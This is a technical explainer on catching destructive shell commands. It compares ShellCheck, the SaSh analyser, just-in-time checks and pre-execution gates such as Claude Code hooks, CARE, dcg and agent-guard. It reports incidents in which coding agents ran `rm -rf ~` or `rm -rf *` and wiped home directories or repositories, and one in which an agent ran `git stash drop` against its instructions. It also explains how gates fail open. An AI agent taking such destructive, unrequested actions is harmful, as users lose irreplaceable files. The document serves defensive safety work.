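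The current directory matters most for `rm -rf *`, which gets the same info message in a folder of temporary files as in one that holds years of work. Telling the linter the current directory wouldn't always help, because the harness's own record of it can be wrong. In *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported that the agent asked to run `pwd`, which prints the current directory, in a folder called `backend`. The command ran in the project's main folder instead, but Cursor's session data later listed `backend` as the current directory.

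Aliases and shell options can also change what a command does. If someone has set `alias clean='rm -rf'`, then `clean /usr` deletes `/usr`, but ShellCheck's `rm` check doesn't run because the first word is `clean`. In bash, the `dotglob` option makes `*` match hidden names, so `rm -rf *` also deletes the `.git` folder that holds a project's history. The option may have been on since the session started, and the command doesn't show whether it is on.

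Many one-liners on Macs run in zsh, which ShellCheck doesn't support, and they have no shebang to identify the shell. ShellCheck therefore checks them as bash, so its results may be wrong. By default, zsh doesn't split unquoted variables at spaces, so SC2086 is a false alarm for `rm -r $dir`. On the other hand, `rm **/*.tmp` deletes files only one folder down under bash's default settings, but at every depth in zsh.

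### Four deletions by Claude Code

Lazarek and colleagues compared SaSh with ShellCheck on a benchmark that includes six programs from reports about Claude Code. Each program is one to four lines long, and SaSh detected all eight of their bugs. These are the four programs in which the agent deleted the wrong folder or files. The verdicts leave out SC2148, which doesn't apply when the user has specified the shell.

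| Report | What ran | What it deleted | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue 12637 | probably `rm -rf ~` | the home directory | no warning |
| Reddit post | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | the home directory | no warning |
| GitHub issue 17410 | `rm -rf *` in the wrong folder | the contents of the project's main folder | SC2035, and SC2164 if the line included an unchecked `cd` |
| GitHub issue 24319 | `rm -rf` with a line break turned into a space | unintended folders, including the project's cache | probably no warning |

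Issue 12637 dates from 28 November 2025. According to Docker's *Coding agent horror stories*, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. It then tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` started.

Zhong and colleagues list the command as `rm -rf *` instead. But that wouldn't delete the home directory just because a folder named `~` was among the matches, since the shell doesn't expand a tilde that comes from a file name. The command would have had to run in the home directory itself. ShellCheck would report SC2035 for this version, but not because of the danger to the home directory.

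The agent could have removed the folder safely with `rm -r ./~`. ShellCheck warns about neither that command nor the destructive one.

Another rule, SC2088, might have caught the original mistake. It warns that a tilde doesn't expand inside quotes, so it would report `mkdir -p "~/backup"`, one way to create such a folder. But its advice to use `$HOME` is dangerous during the clean-up, because it would change `rm -r "~/backup"`, which correctly deletes the misplaced folder, to `rm -r "$HOME/backup"`, which deletes the real backup.

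A Reddit user had asked Claude to clean up packages in an old repository. The resulting command named three project folders and then an extra `~/`, the home directory. In the post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user quotes Claude's later explanation that the command would delete the desktop, documents, downloads, stored passwords and application data.

There is no syntax error here, and the three project folders were presumably meant to go. ShellCheck's response would also depend on how the agent wrote the last path. For a user called Sam, all of these delete the same home directory:

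```
rm -rf plan/ ~/              no warning
rm -rf plan/ /Users/sam      no warning
rm -rf plan/ "$HOME"         no warning
rm -rf plan/ "$HOME/"        SC2115
```

The final slash triggers the warning, and adding the recommended `:?` guard would silence it without saving Sam's files.

Other agents make the same mistake. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user reported that Cursor ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la` after being asked to fix a web demo. The Mac's built-in protections blocked some deletions, but the user still lost personal files. ShellCheck's `rm` check would not flag this command either.

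**A session that lost its place.** In issue 17410, the agent meant to empty a folder called `Builds/Xcode`. According to Zhong and colleagues, the user interrupted a command, Claude Code's session lost track of its current directory, and `rm -rf *` ran in the project's main folder. Lazarek and colleagues describe the bug as a failed `cd` followed by `rm -rf *`. The difference matters for the verdict:

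| What the linter receives | ShellCheck |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf *`, after an earlier `cd` | SC2035 |
| `cd Builds/Xcode; rm -rf *` | SC2164 and SC2035 |
| `cd Builds/Xcode && rm -rf *` | SC2035 |

If the agent had changed directory in an earlier command, ShellCheck would flag the deletion only with SC2035, which recommends `./*` instead of `*`. That change would have deleted the same files. If both commands had been on one line, separated by a semicolon, SC2164 would have warned that the `cd` could fail.

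`rm -rf Builds/Xcode/*` would have been safer than any of these, since it deletes the intended files when run from the project's main folder and usually matches nothing elsewhere. The `*` normally skips hidden names, so the project's `.git` folder and any committed work probably survived. In another case from the study by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the main folder instead of a build folder and destroyed `.git`, including at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else.

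**A line break that became a space.** The title of issue 24319 says that Claude Code's shell tool treated line breaks as spaces, which made `rm -rf` delete unintended directories. This invented example shows how that can happen:

```
what the agent wrote     rm -rf .next
                         ls src

what the shell got       rm -rf .next ls src
```

`.next` is a cache folder that the web framework Next.js creates and can rebuild. The agent's version deletes the cache and then lists the contents of `src`. The shell's version deletes `src` too. ShellCheck reports nothing in either version, so checking the text after the conversion would help only if the second line contained a path on ShellCheck's list, such as `/usr`.

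The other two Claude programs in the benchmark also involve ordinary commands. In issue 24787, the agent ran `mkdir -p`, which succeeds without a warning if the folder already exists, and later removed the folder without checking its contents. Lazarek and colleagues say the program deleted the only copy of a file. The last program, based on issue 17925, overwrites a file because of a redirection mistake. The issue's title mentions leftover files called `nul` on Windows. The Windows command shell discards anything sent to `nul`, but bash can treat it as an ordinary file name.

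### Holen's advice for commands that people copy

People also get one-liners from documentation, often with gaps to fill in. In a blog post, Holen's *Two simple tips for shell commands in tech docs* recommends two habits for authors. One concerns placeholders like the one in this command, which installs a version of Java:

```
sudo apt-get install openjdk-<VERSION>-jdk
```

If the reader forgets to replace `<VERSION>`, the shell treats the angle brackets as redirections. It tries to read from a file called `VERSION` and write to one called `-jdk`. If `VERSION` doesn't exist, the reader gets a confusing error. If it does, the shell creates or empties `-jdk`, and a later command such as `grep VERSION *` fails because it treats that file name as an option.

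Holen gives an example with worse consequences, `grep <alias name> ~/.bashrc`. If a file called `alias` exists, the shell empties `.bashrc`, which holds the user's bash settings, before `grep` starts.

Holen's alternative is `openjdk-${VERSION?}-jdk`. If `VERSION` is unset, the shell prints an error that names the variable and doesn't run the command. But Holen notes that if the reader's session already contains a variable with the same name, the command runs with that variable's value.

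For deletions, the `:?` form is safer, since `?` alone lets an empty value through.

The other habit is to join consecutive commands with `&&`:

```
sudo apt-get update &&
sudo apt-get install openjdk-${VERSION?}-jdk
```

The `&&` stops the sequence after a failure and also makes the shell read both lines before it runs either. Without it, `sudo` may prompt for a password and read the second pasted line as the password. The reader then enters the real password, the first command runs, and nothing shows that the second never ran.

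The same habit would prevent some of the agents' mistakes, such as running `rm -rf *` after a failed `cd`. In the Next.js example, a `&&` after `rm -rf .next` would keep the two commands separate even if the line break became a space. Neither habit helps with `rm -rf plan/ ~/`, which has no variable that could be empty and no earlier command that could fail.

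## Which dangers depend on facts known only at run time?

The same command can be harmless on one run and destructive on the next because of a fact that doesn't appear in its text. There are five main kinds of missing fact:

| Missing fact | Command | Harmless if | Harmful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| a value from input, the environment or command output | `rm -rf "/srv/$1"` | `$1` is `cache` | `$1` is empty |
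| which files exist | `mv *.txt` | three files match | two files match |
| whether an earlier command failed | `cp -r photos /mnt/backup; rm -r photos` | the copy succeeds | the backup disk is full |
| what an external program does | `make clean` | it deletes compiled files | it also deletes source files |
| code that the script builds or downloads | `curl ... \| sh` | the download is an installer | the download deletes files |

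None of the ShellCheck rules described so far covers these dangers.

In the `mv` example, the user forgot to give a destination. `mv` treats its last argument as the destination, so if the folder contains only `draft.txt` and `thesis.txt`, the command replaces the thesis with the draft. If the folder contains a third text file, the command prints an error and moves nothing.

`make` runs whatever commands the project's own Makefile lists under `clean`, so you can't tell from the `make` manual what `make clean` will delete. Zhong and colleagues built 11 test tasks around this problem, each with a routine command that had hidden destructive effects. They ran some of the tests in YoloFS, a file system that holds back changes until the user accepts them. In one test, an optimisation program deleted a README file and overwrote a source file. Claude noticed this only after the program had run, when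 it saw the list of changed files, and then undid the changes.

Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis (2021) argue in *Unix Shell Programming* that these unknowns leave static analysis, which examines code without running it, with two bad options. It can assume that variables and files will be the same when the script runs, which is sometimes wrong, or it can assume the worst about everything that might change, which makes it useless. SaSh, the analyser that found bugs in Claude Code's commands, is an attempt at a workable compromise.

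### How SaSh follows the Steam script

SaSh uses symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths using symbols for values it can't determine. It works through the script in order, as a shell would, but never starts `rm` or any other program. As it goes, it records any conditions that each symbol must meet. Where the script can go two ways, SaSh copies its record and follows both.

Along the way, it collects requirements, such as "this command must not delete a critical path". A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then tests each requirement against the conditions on that execution path.

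For the Steam script, the two paths look like this:

| Step | `cd` succeeds | `cd` fails |
|---|---|---|
| `${0%/*}` | unknown text | unknown text |
| `cd` | the text must name a folder | no output |
| `echo $PWD` | prints the folder's path | doesn't run |
| `STEAMROOT` | an unknown folder | empty |
| `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` | empties that folder | deletes `/*` |
| Can the deletion be safe? | yes | no |

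SaSh reports the path on the right with the message "Deletion of /* due to empty $STEAMROOT". Because the `&&` makes the next command depend on `cd`, SaSh considers the case where `cd` fails, but it doesn't determine which ways of starting the script cause that failure.

On the left, the unknown folder could be the root directory, but it could also be `/opt/steam`, so the requirement can be met and SaSh gives no warning. The repaired script tests for an empty variable, which leaves only this path, so SaSh accepts it. By the same logic, SaSh wouldn't warn about the unlikely case where someone starts the repaired script from the root directory.

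Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, a workshop paper that preceded SaSh, show how much can depend on a condition. Simplified, they compare these two repairs:

```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*; fi
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")"  = "/" ]; then rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*; fi
```

`realpath` prints the full path of the folder. The upper line empties the folder unless it is the root directory, which also covers the unlikely case above. The lower line differs by one character and empties the folder only if it is the root directory. ShellCheck gives the same warning for both lines, but an analysis that tracks the condition through to the `rm` can distinguish them.

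### Commands, files and words in SaSh

SaSh can't look inside `rm`, which is a separate program, so it relies on a specification that a person wrote. For `rm -r x`, this amounts to:

```
before        x is a folder, or a file that some command has read
on success    x no longer exists
on failure    nothing has changed
```

The condition about reading is a rough test for data loss, since a script that deletes a file nobody has read may destroy the only copy. SaSh gives `sudo rm` the same effects as `rm`, so it covers the `sudo rm` case that ShellCheck's check misses.

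To keep track of these effects, SaSh has a simple model of the file system. It lists the paths that the script uses and marks each as a file, a folder, deleted or unknown, and as read or unread. This is enough to detect a file that one command creates and the next overwrites:

| Command | Record for `x.txt` afterwards |
|---|---|
| `mv a x.txt` | file, unread |
| `mv b x.txt` | warning, because the script overwrites an unread file |

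Under these rules, putting `cat x.txt` between the two commands would mark the file as read and remove the warning, but the second `mv` would still destroy the contents.

SaSh's model uses a flat list, which doesn't record which files are inside which folders. SaSh can detect that `cat` will fail in `rm a.txt; cat a.txt`, but not in `rm -r "$1"` followed by `cat "$1/config"`, an example from the workshop paper by Lazarek and colleagues. The second `cat` must fail too, because deleting a folder also deletes its contents.

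The remaining difficulty is that a word can expand to too many possible results to list. SaSh therefore tracks three properties of an unknown word: any fixed prefix, any fixed suffix, and the number of separate arguments, or fields, the shell may split it into.

| Word | Prefix | Suffix | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"$1/usr"` | none | `/usr` | 1 |
| `$1/usr` | none | `/usr` | 1 or more |
| `/usr/$1` | `/usr/` | none | 1 or more |
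| `$((i+1))` | none | none | 1 |

In the second row, `rm -rf $1/usr` could receive several paths. If the value of `$1` ends in a space, one of them is `/usr`. SaSh can identify this danger because it keeps the `/usr` suffix.

In 2001, Apple's iTunes 2.0 installer erased users' drives because of a word-splitting bug. Slides for the workshop talk by Lazarek and colleagues illustrate the bug with an unquoted path to a folder on a disk called `drive 2`. The shell splits the path at the space, so `rm` deletes `/mnt/drive`, a different disk.

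SaSh discards everything else about an unknown word. It also doesn't look up which files exist, so it treats a wildcard as an unknown word with at least one field and can't determine whether `*.txt` will match two files or three.

### Searching the dangerous branches first

The Steam script has 83 branching points before the `rm`. If each were an independent two-way choice, there would be about 10 trillion trillion paths. SaSh reduces the number by merging paths that no longer differ in anything it tracks and by normally following a loop only three times. A large script can still have too many paths for it to finish analyzing.

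SaSh therefore starts with a quick search for trouble. At each branch, it counts the commands on either side that can destroy something and follows only the side with more of them:

```
if [ -e $X ]; then rm $Y; else echo skip; fi
```

Here the quick search takes the `rm` branch and skips the `echo` branch. It can use up to a third of the time allowed, and then the regular search goes back to the skipped branches.

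With the quick search, SaSh took less than 30 seconds to find a bug in debootstrap, a program that installs a basic Debian system in a directory, but without it SaSh didn't find the bug in an hour. If the user left out the second argument, an old version of debootstrap could delete the current directory, which was the home directory of the person who reported the bug. The deletion is on line 510 of a 518-line script, after a 20-branch loop that handles the program's options.

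### How well SaSh did

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh and ShellCheck on the same 116 bugs in 61 programs. SaSh found 115 and ShellCheck found 42. SaSh found 97 within one second and all 115 within a minute, and it gave no warnings about the bugs once they were repaired. The researchers also rewrote some scripts to do the same thing with different code, such as by moving the slash in the Steam script. SaSh found all 42 bugs in these rewritten scripts, while ShellCheck found none.

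Tests of three versions show where the speed and the extra detections come from:

| Version of SaSh | Bugs found in 1 second | Most bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| no optimisations, and any command may fail | 82 | 97 |
| assumes success where the script doesn't test for failure | 98 | 111 |
| the same, plus the quick search | 97 | 115 |

Most of the gain comes from considering fewer failures. The quick search finds only four more bugs, all of which take longer than a second.

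SaSh would probably score lower than 115 on a fresh set of bugs, because the researchers chose its eight categories of misbehaviour after reviewing the benchmark used to test it. Many of the 116 bugs have nothing to do with deletion, since the categories include conditions that never change and functions that don't exist. Two scripts account for 30 of the bugs.

Despite the perfect score, the evidence on false alarms is narrow. The researchers also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts, which would have been a good test for false alarms, but they reported only how long it took. SaSh finished 110 of them within a minute and had still not finished three after an hour.

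Code that nobody had chosen for its bugs is a better test of SaSh's usefulness. In the weeks before they submitted the paper, the researchers used SaSh to find 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and Next.js. They checked each bug by hand and reported it with a fix, and maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes by the time of writing. The paper doesn't give the number of false warnings.

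Going by the descriptions in the paper's appendix, 22 of the 70 bugs could make a script delete the wrong files. Twelve of these are in the compiler for P4, a language for programming network equipment. Nearly all of the 22 come from spaces in paths or missing quotes, so ShellCheck's quoting rules would probably have flagged most of them too, some only at the "info" level. Most of the bugs that need SaSh's deeper analysis are less destructive, such as error checks that never run.

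### The bug that depended on intent

The one bug that SaSh missed is also in debootstrap. A user can run the program with `--print-debs` and the name of a folder to list the packages that an installation would need. The script prints the list and then deletes the folder.

The code alone doesn't show that this deletion is a mistake, because many scripts are meant to delete a folder that the user names. It is wrong here because someone who asks for a list doesn't expect to lose a folder. SaSh could treat every folder named by the user as critical, but it would then warn about every script that is meant to delete one.

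Waiting until the script runs wouldn't solve this, because the deletion would still look like any other, even with the folder's name and contents available.

### What SaSh leaves out

SaSh comes with a small library of command specifications and treats any command without one as having no effect. A script that calls a clean-up program that has no specification therefore passes, whatever the program deletes.

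*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce command specifications automatically. A language model first extracts a command's options from its manual. Caruca then runs the command with many combinations of options and files in an isolated environment and records what changes. For `rm`, it generates about 8.7 million combinations.

Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands. The exception was `git`, which needs an existing repository that Caruca doesn't create, so it doesn't cover `git reset --hard`. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which can change what a command does. No general specification can cover `make clean`, because its effect depends on each project's Makefile.

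SaSh considers a command's failure only where the script tests for it, for example with `&&`, `||` or `if`. In `cp -r photos /mnt/backup; rm -r photos`, it assumes that the copy succeeds, so it doesn't warn that `rm` will delete the photos even if the copy fails. It also assumes that a command either succeeds or fails completely, although `cp` can copy half the photos before the disk fills up.

This makes SaSh weaker in some cases where ShellCheck's simpler approach works. For example, SC2164 warns about a `cd` because the script doesn't test whether it failed.

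**Clean-up code in traps.** The shell's `trap` command stores code to run later, often when the script ends:

```
trap 'rm -rf "$tmp/"*' EXIT
```

If `tmp` is empty at that point, this does the same damage as the Steam line. SaSh doesn't interpret `trap`, because the stored code can run at almost any moment. This is a significant gap, since scripts often put their deletions in `trap` code.

A script can run code that isn't written in it. The `eval` command runs text as shell code, and `.` runs the contents of another file. SaSh analyses the code these commands run only if it can determine the full text of their argument. It can analyse `eval "rm -rf /usr"`, but not `eval "$1"`, because whoever starts the script supplies the code.

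### Checking just before a command runs

Greenberg and colleagues instead proposed just-in-time analysis, which pauses the script before each command, when most of the missing values are available, and analyses that command. They suggested that this could catch misuse of a command at run time, before it does any damage.

Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues (2022) built PaSh-JIT, a system that works this way, and describe it in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*. It is designed to speed up scripts by spreading work over several processors. They mention safety monitoring as a possible future use but didn't build or test it.

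Before the script starts, PaSh-JIT replaces suitable commands with calls to itself. When the shell reaches one of these calls, PaSh-JIT does the following:

1. It saves the shell's variables, options and latest exit status.
2. It fills in the command's variables from the saved values.
3. It tries to produce a faster version of the command.
4. It restores the shell's state and runs the faster version, or the original if it couldn't produce one.

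In the Steam script, a safety check at the second step would receive `/*`, even if the slash were moved to the assignment. It wouldn't need symbols, a solver or 83 branches.

Some values are still missing at that point. PaSh-JIT doesn't run command substitutions early, because doing so could change files or variables. It therefore can't fully analyse `rm -rf "$(get_dir)/tmp"` and runs the original command. This is sensible for a tool that only makes scripts faster, but a safety check would have to block commands it couldn't analyse or ask the user about them.

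| Fact | SaSh, before the script starts | A check just before the command |
|---|---|---|
| values | symbols with conditions | available, except for command output within the line |
| which files exist | only what the script's own commands imply | available |
| whether an earlier command failed | both outcomes, if the script tests for failure | available |
| what an external program does | only with a specification | only with a specification |
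| code built in a variable | only if SaSh can determine the text | available |
| code from `curl ... \| sh` | no | no, as the download hasn't started |
| what the author intended | no | no |

Each pause also took about 47 milliseconds in a worst-case test, where a loop that ran `echo hi` 100 times took 4.7 seconds with PaSh-JIT and 0.008 seconds in plain bash. That delay would hardly matter for a check that paused only before deletions. PaSh-JIT gave the same result as bash on 406 of 408 tests of standard shell behaviour. It doesn't support interactive use, so it couldn't check commands typed at a terminal.

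### The price of acting late

A just-in-time check covers only the run in progress. When Valve's developers started the Steam script normally, `STEAMROOT` held the right folder, and a check at the `rm` would have found nothing wrong. The first warning would have appeared on the computer of a user whose `cd` failed. The check would have saved that user's files, but the script would have stopped partway through, and Valve would still have shipped the bug. SaSh could have warned the developers before the release.

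Stopping late can also waste a lot of time, even if it does no other harm. In their workshop paper, Lazarek and colleagues give the example of computations that take days, where a quick check at the start is much more useful than an error near the end.

One proposal, under the motto "better late than sorry", is to combine the two approaches. Static analysis would check as much as it can before the script runs, and a monitor would watch the remaining commands and stop the script before a dangerous one. Users would still face some overhead and some errors at run time, but only for the parts that the analysis couldn't settle.

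The same idea could apply to downloaded code. The paper imagines a program called `verify` that sits between the download and the shell:

```
curl ... | verify --no-RW ~/mine | sh
```

The installer's text isn't available when the user types the command, but `verify` would receive it before any of the downloaded code runs and check that the installer doesn't read or change anything in `~/mine`. If `verify` couldn't establish this from the text, it would add checks that run along with the installer.

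## Should an agent harness lint every command before running it?

A harness can run ShellCheck on every command, but it shouldn't block a command just because ShellCheck reports something. Most of ShellCheck's messages are about mistakes that do little damage, while many of the agent commands that have deleted people's files trigger no relevant warning. For one-liners, checking what a command does and which files it affects catches more than ShellCheck does. ShellCheck is better suited to the script files that agents write.

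### How a pre-execution gate works

A pre-execution gate is a check that runs after the model has produced a command and before the shell receives it. In Claude Code, users can build one with a hook, a program that the harness starts at a set point in a session. Anthropic documents a hook that blocks `rm -rf`:

1. The model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`.
2. Claude Code starts the hook and sends it the command, the current directory and other details as JSON.
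3. The hook finds `rm -rf` in the command and returns "deny" with a reason.
4. Claude Code doesn't run the command, and it shows the model the reason.

A hook can also return "allow", "ask" (the user decides), or "defer" (an automated session pauses until another program decides). If it returns nothing, the command goes through the harness's usual permission process. When hooks disagree, "deny" overrides everything else, so adding a ShellCheck hook doesn't weaken other guards.

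Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the same kind of hook. According to OpenAI, it starts all matching hooks at once and doesn't run a user's own hook until someone has reviewed and trusted it.

ShellCheck can't serve as the hook by itself, because Claude Code interprets exit statuses differently:

| Exit status | Meaning in ShellCheck | Effect in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no issues | the hook has no objection |
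| 1 | some issues | the user gets an error notice, and the command continues |
| 2 | some files could not be processed | Claude Code blocks the command |

A harness that used ShellCheck directly as a hook would let through commands it warned about and block commands it couldn't read. The hook therefore needs a short script that turns ShellCheck's output into a decision.

That script can also fail, and by default a hook that crashes or times out doesn't stop the command. Setting `onFailure: "block"` makes these failures block the command, but it also treats exit status 1 as a failure. If ShellCheck itself were the hook, Claude Code would block a command over a style message.

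The Semgrep hook by Monperrus fails in another way. It puts each one-liner in a temporary file under a bash shebang, which would also stop ShellCheck from reporting SC2148. It blocks the command if Semgrep returns anything but 0, so if Semgrep isn't installed, it blocks every command with the message that piping downloads into a shell is forbidden.

### Three uses for ShellCheck

| Use | When ShellCheck runs | What happens after a warning |
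|---|---|---|
| blocking one-liners | before each command | the command doesn't run |
| checking script files | after the agent writes a script | the agent gets the warning and edits the file |
| prompting a rewrite | before each command | the command doesn't run, and the agent gets advice for a new version |

A gate that blocked every command with a ShellCheck error, warning or info message would stop roughly 4% of the one-liners written by Yu and colleagues' Bash model. The rate would probably be higher for a model trained without ShellCheck, because half of the Yu model's reward in the last stage of training depended on ShellCheck finding nothing.

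ShellCheck has more context in a script file than in a one-liner, and the script may run many times with inputs the agent never tried. A warning about paths with spaces is therefore more useful in a script than in a one-liner where the agent has already supplied the path. Claude Code can run a hook after the model writes or edits a file. The hook can't prevent the edit, but the script hasn't run yet, so sending the warnings back to the model is enough. A FileChanged hook covers files that other programs change.

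A harness can send the warning to the agent and have it rewrite the command, so a false alarm takes a little time but doesn't interrupt a person. For `cd build; rm -rf *`, the hook could deny the command and recommend `cd build && rm -rf *`. The hook should use its own wording because ShellCheck usually suggests `|| exit`, which can end a live session.

A hook can also edit the command itself, using the fixes ShellCheck generates for some warnings. Doing so automatically is riskier than asking the agent to fix the command, because added quotes can break some commands and the agent may not expect the change. In Claude Code's auto mode, a safety review covers the command the model wrote, so the harness may refuse a version that a hook has altered.

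### CARE, the nearest test

No published study appears to have tested ShellCheck as a gate for agents' commands. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It built a checker for this purpose and tested it on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands.

CARE's static version doesn't use a language model. It gives each command four scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up according to fixed weights. This is how it scores `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which copies a build folder to another machine:

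| Layer | What it considers | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| meaning | the kind of command, such as read-only, network or destructive | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| paths | how sensitive the files are, and whether the command reads or writes them | 0.3 | 0 |
| patterns | matches with 139 rules for known dangers | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| syntax | risky structures, such as piping data into a shell | 0.1 | 0 |

The total is 0.345. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, denies those that score 0.35 or more, and treats the rest as doubtful. The static version also blocks doubtful commands, so it blocks this harmless copy. The full version refers some doubtful commands to a language model, which allowed this one.

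The results below are numbers of commands, calculated from the published percentages. "Destructive" commands are a subgroup of the dangerous ones. Granite Guardian is an IBM model for detecting unsafe text.

| Gate | Dangerous commands caught (of 220) | Destructive commands caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 329) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 38 | 13 | 0 | 0.01 ms |
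| CARE, static | 167 | 23 | 6 | 0.34 ms |
| CARE, full | 167 | 23 | 3 | 2.32 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 181 | 24 | 151 | 17.25 ms |

The static version caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands, with a false-alarm rate of 1.82%. The regular expressions caught only 17.27%, but they caught half of the destructive commands with no false alarms. A short list of patterns is therefore more useful for preventing file loss than for catching dangerous commands in general.

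Most of the dangerous commands come from collections of simulated attacks, and many involve stealing passwords or installing hidden programs. Only 26 are in the destructive group, so the test is better evidence about attacks than about an agent's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also switched off each layer in turn and measured the effect on F1, a score that combines two shares. Precision is the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous commands that the gate blocked:

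```
precision = 167 / (167 + 6) = 96.5%
recall    = 167 / 220       = 75.9%
F1        = 2 x precision x recall / (precision + recall) = 85.0%
```

| Layer switched off | Dangerous commands caught | False alarms | Loss in F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 167 | 6 | – |
| syntax | 161 | 6 | 1.79 |
| patterns | 134 | 1 | 9.50 |
| paths | 116 | 5 | 16.95 |
| meaning | 93 | 6 | 26.68 |

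These losses suggest that ShellCheck would make a weak gate. It is strongest on syntax, the layer that matters least here. Its `rm` check looks at paths, but only at 15 directories, and it has no general ranking of how harmful commands are. This evidence is indirect, though, and the small loss for syntax doesn't show that a gate can do without a parser, because CARE's path layer takes its paths from the syntax tree.

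A gate that blocked every command with a ShellCheck warning would give the wrong result for two of the paper's examples. The dangerous `rm -rf /var/log/*` deletes a system's logs, but ShellCheck gives neither SC2114 nor SC2115 because that path isn't on its list. The harmless `find /tmp -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm` gets an SC2038 warning about unusual file names.

Liu and colleagues make the related objection that a harness that used ShellCheck to block commands would still need a policy for what to block and a way to leave doubtful commands undecided.

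CARE did less well on new commands. In another test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests, and the researchers ran them in an isolated environment. Static CARE reduced the share that ran successfully from 74.83% without a gate to 37.33%.

### Denials add up over a task

A false alarm can block more than one command, because the agent may try again and trigger the same objection. Liu and colleagues measured this with 300 harmless tasks, so every denial was a false alarm. They gave the agent up to five turns for each task.

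| Gate | Denials | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 196 | 1.69 |
| 22 regular expressions | 5 | 191 | 1.71 |
| CARE, static | 16 | 193 | 1.74 |
| CARE, full | 4 | 196 | 1.70 |
| Granite Guardian | 529 | 148 | 2.86 |

Granite Guardian issued 131 denials when the agent had one turn per task and four times as many when the agent had five. With five turns, the agent solved 48 fewer tasks than it did without a gate.

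The differences between the other gates are too small to rank them. Agents completed fewer tasks with the regular expressions than with static CARE, even though the regular expressions denied fewer commands, but this is probably chance. Occasional false alarms seem to do little harm to an agent's work, but hundreds of them are harmful.

By this measure, even a broad ShellCheck gate might be tolerable. At a 4% denial rate, it would block about 12 of 300 single commands, and ShellCheck's messages usually explain how to fix the problem. The stronger objection is that most of those denials would prevent nothing serious.

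### What two agent guards check

Some developers have written gates specifically for agents. Emanuel and Gordon's *destructive_command_guard*, or dcg, works with Claude Code, Codex and several other agents. Its default rules cover, among other things, Git commands that can destroy uncommitted work and dangerous uses of `rm -rf` outside temporary folders. Users can add rules for databases, cloud services and other systems.

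dcg can block commands that ShellCheck accepts because they contain no mistake. For example, it blocks `git reset --hard` and recommends saving the changes with `git stash` first. According to its documentation, it should also block `rm -rf /home/alice/thesis`.

dcg also flags some routine commands. Its documentation gives `rm -rf ./build` as an example of a command that a project may want to exempt. This command deletes files that the next build will recreate. Like ShellCheck, dcg can't tell from the text alone whether a folder holds compiled files or the only copy of a thesis, so it flags both deletions.

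dcg mainly matches patterns, but it tries to separate commands from ordinary text. It blocks `rm -rf /` and allows `grep "rm -rf"`, which only searches for those words. For code embedded in a command, such as a short Python program, it uses a syntax tree.

Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* has a different purpose. Apache Magpie is a framework for agents that help to maintain software projects, and its guard enforces rules about Git and `gh`, the command-line tool for GitHub. It blocks these actions, among others:

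- force-pushing a branch that has no new commits, which would close its pull request
- revealing a security fix in the title or text of a public pull request
- notifying people who aren't involved in a pull request

None of the listed rules concerns `rm`. A gate can check facts that a linter can't find in the command. For the force-push rule, the guard runs Git to find out whether the branch contains any new commits, and the danger depends on the answer.

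The project's documentation argues that an agent follows written instructions most of the time, which isn't good enough when one mistake becomes public. One example is the agent that ran `git stash drop` against its project's written instructions. When the guard denies a command, it gives the model the reason and a fix. The documentation also says the guard doesn't replace a sandbox, which limits the files and systems a command can reach.

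The tools respond differently when they can't parse a command:

| Tool | Response to a parse error |
|---|---|
| CARE | denies the command if it contains a high-risk word |
| agent-guard | denies the command if it names `git` or `gh`, and otherwise allows it |
| dcg | for embedded code, allows the command with a warning after a quick search for critical patterns; a strict mode blocks it |
| ShellCheck | reports the syntax error but doesn't run its `rm` check |

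Parse errors aren't rare. In one of CARE's tests, its parser failed on 11% of 65 dangerous bash commands.

The stated reason for *destructive_command_guard*'s default is that blocking a legitimate command disrupts work more than missing a dangerous one. For the same reason, the tool allows any command whose analysis takes more than 200 milliseconds. This trade-off may be right for a person at a terminal, but an agent can usually rewrite an unreadable command in seconds, so it makes more sense to deny one that appears to delete something. Apache Magpie takes roughly this approach for Git.

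### Two harmful commands in a thousand

CARE's main test had two dangerous commands for every three safe ones. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer in an agent's real work, so a smaller share of the commands a gate flags would be dangerous.

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands and two of them are harmful. A gate that catches 75.91% of harmful commands will catch 1.5 of the two on average. The number of false alarms depends on how the gate treats the other 998:

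| | False-alarm rate of 1.82% | False-alarm rate of 15.94% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands blocked | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless commands blocked | 18 | 159 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| False alarms for each harmful command caught | 12 | 105 |

Both rates come from static CARE. The lower one is from the main test, and the higher one is the worst of three results on other commands. The higher rate is probably too high, because the safe commands came from a collection that included many chosen to look dangerous.

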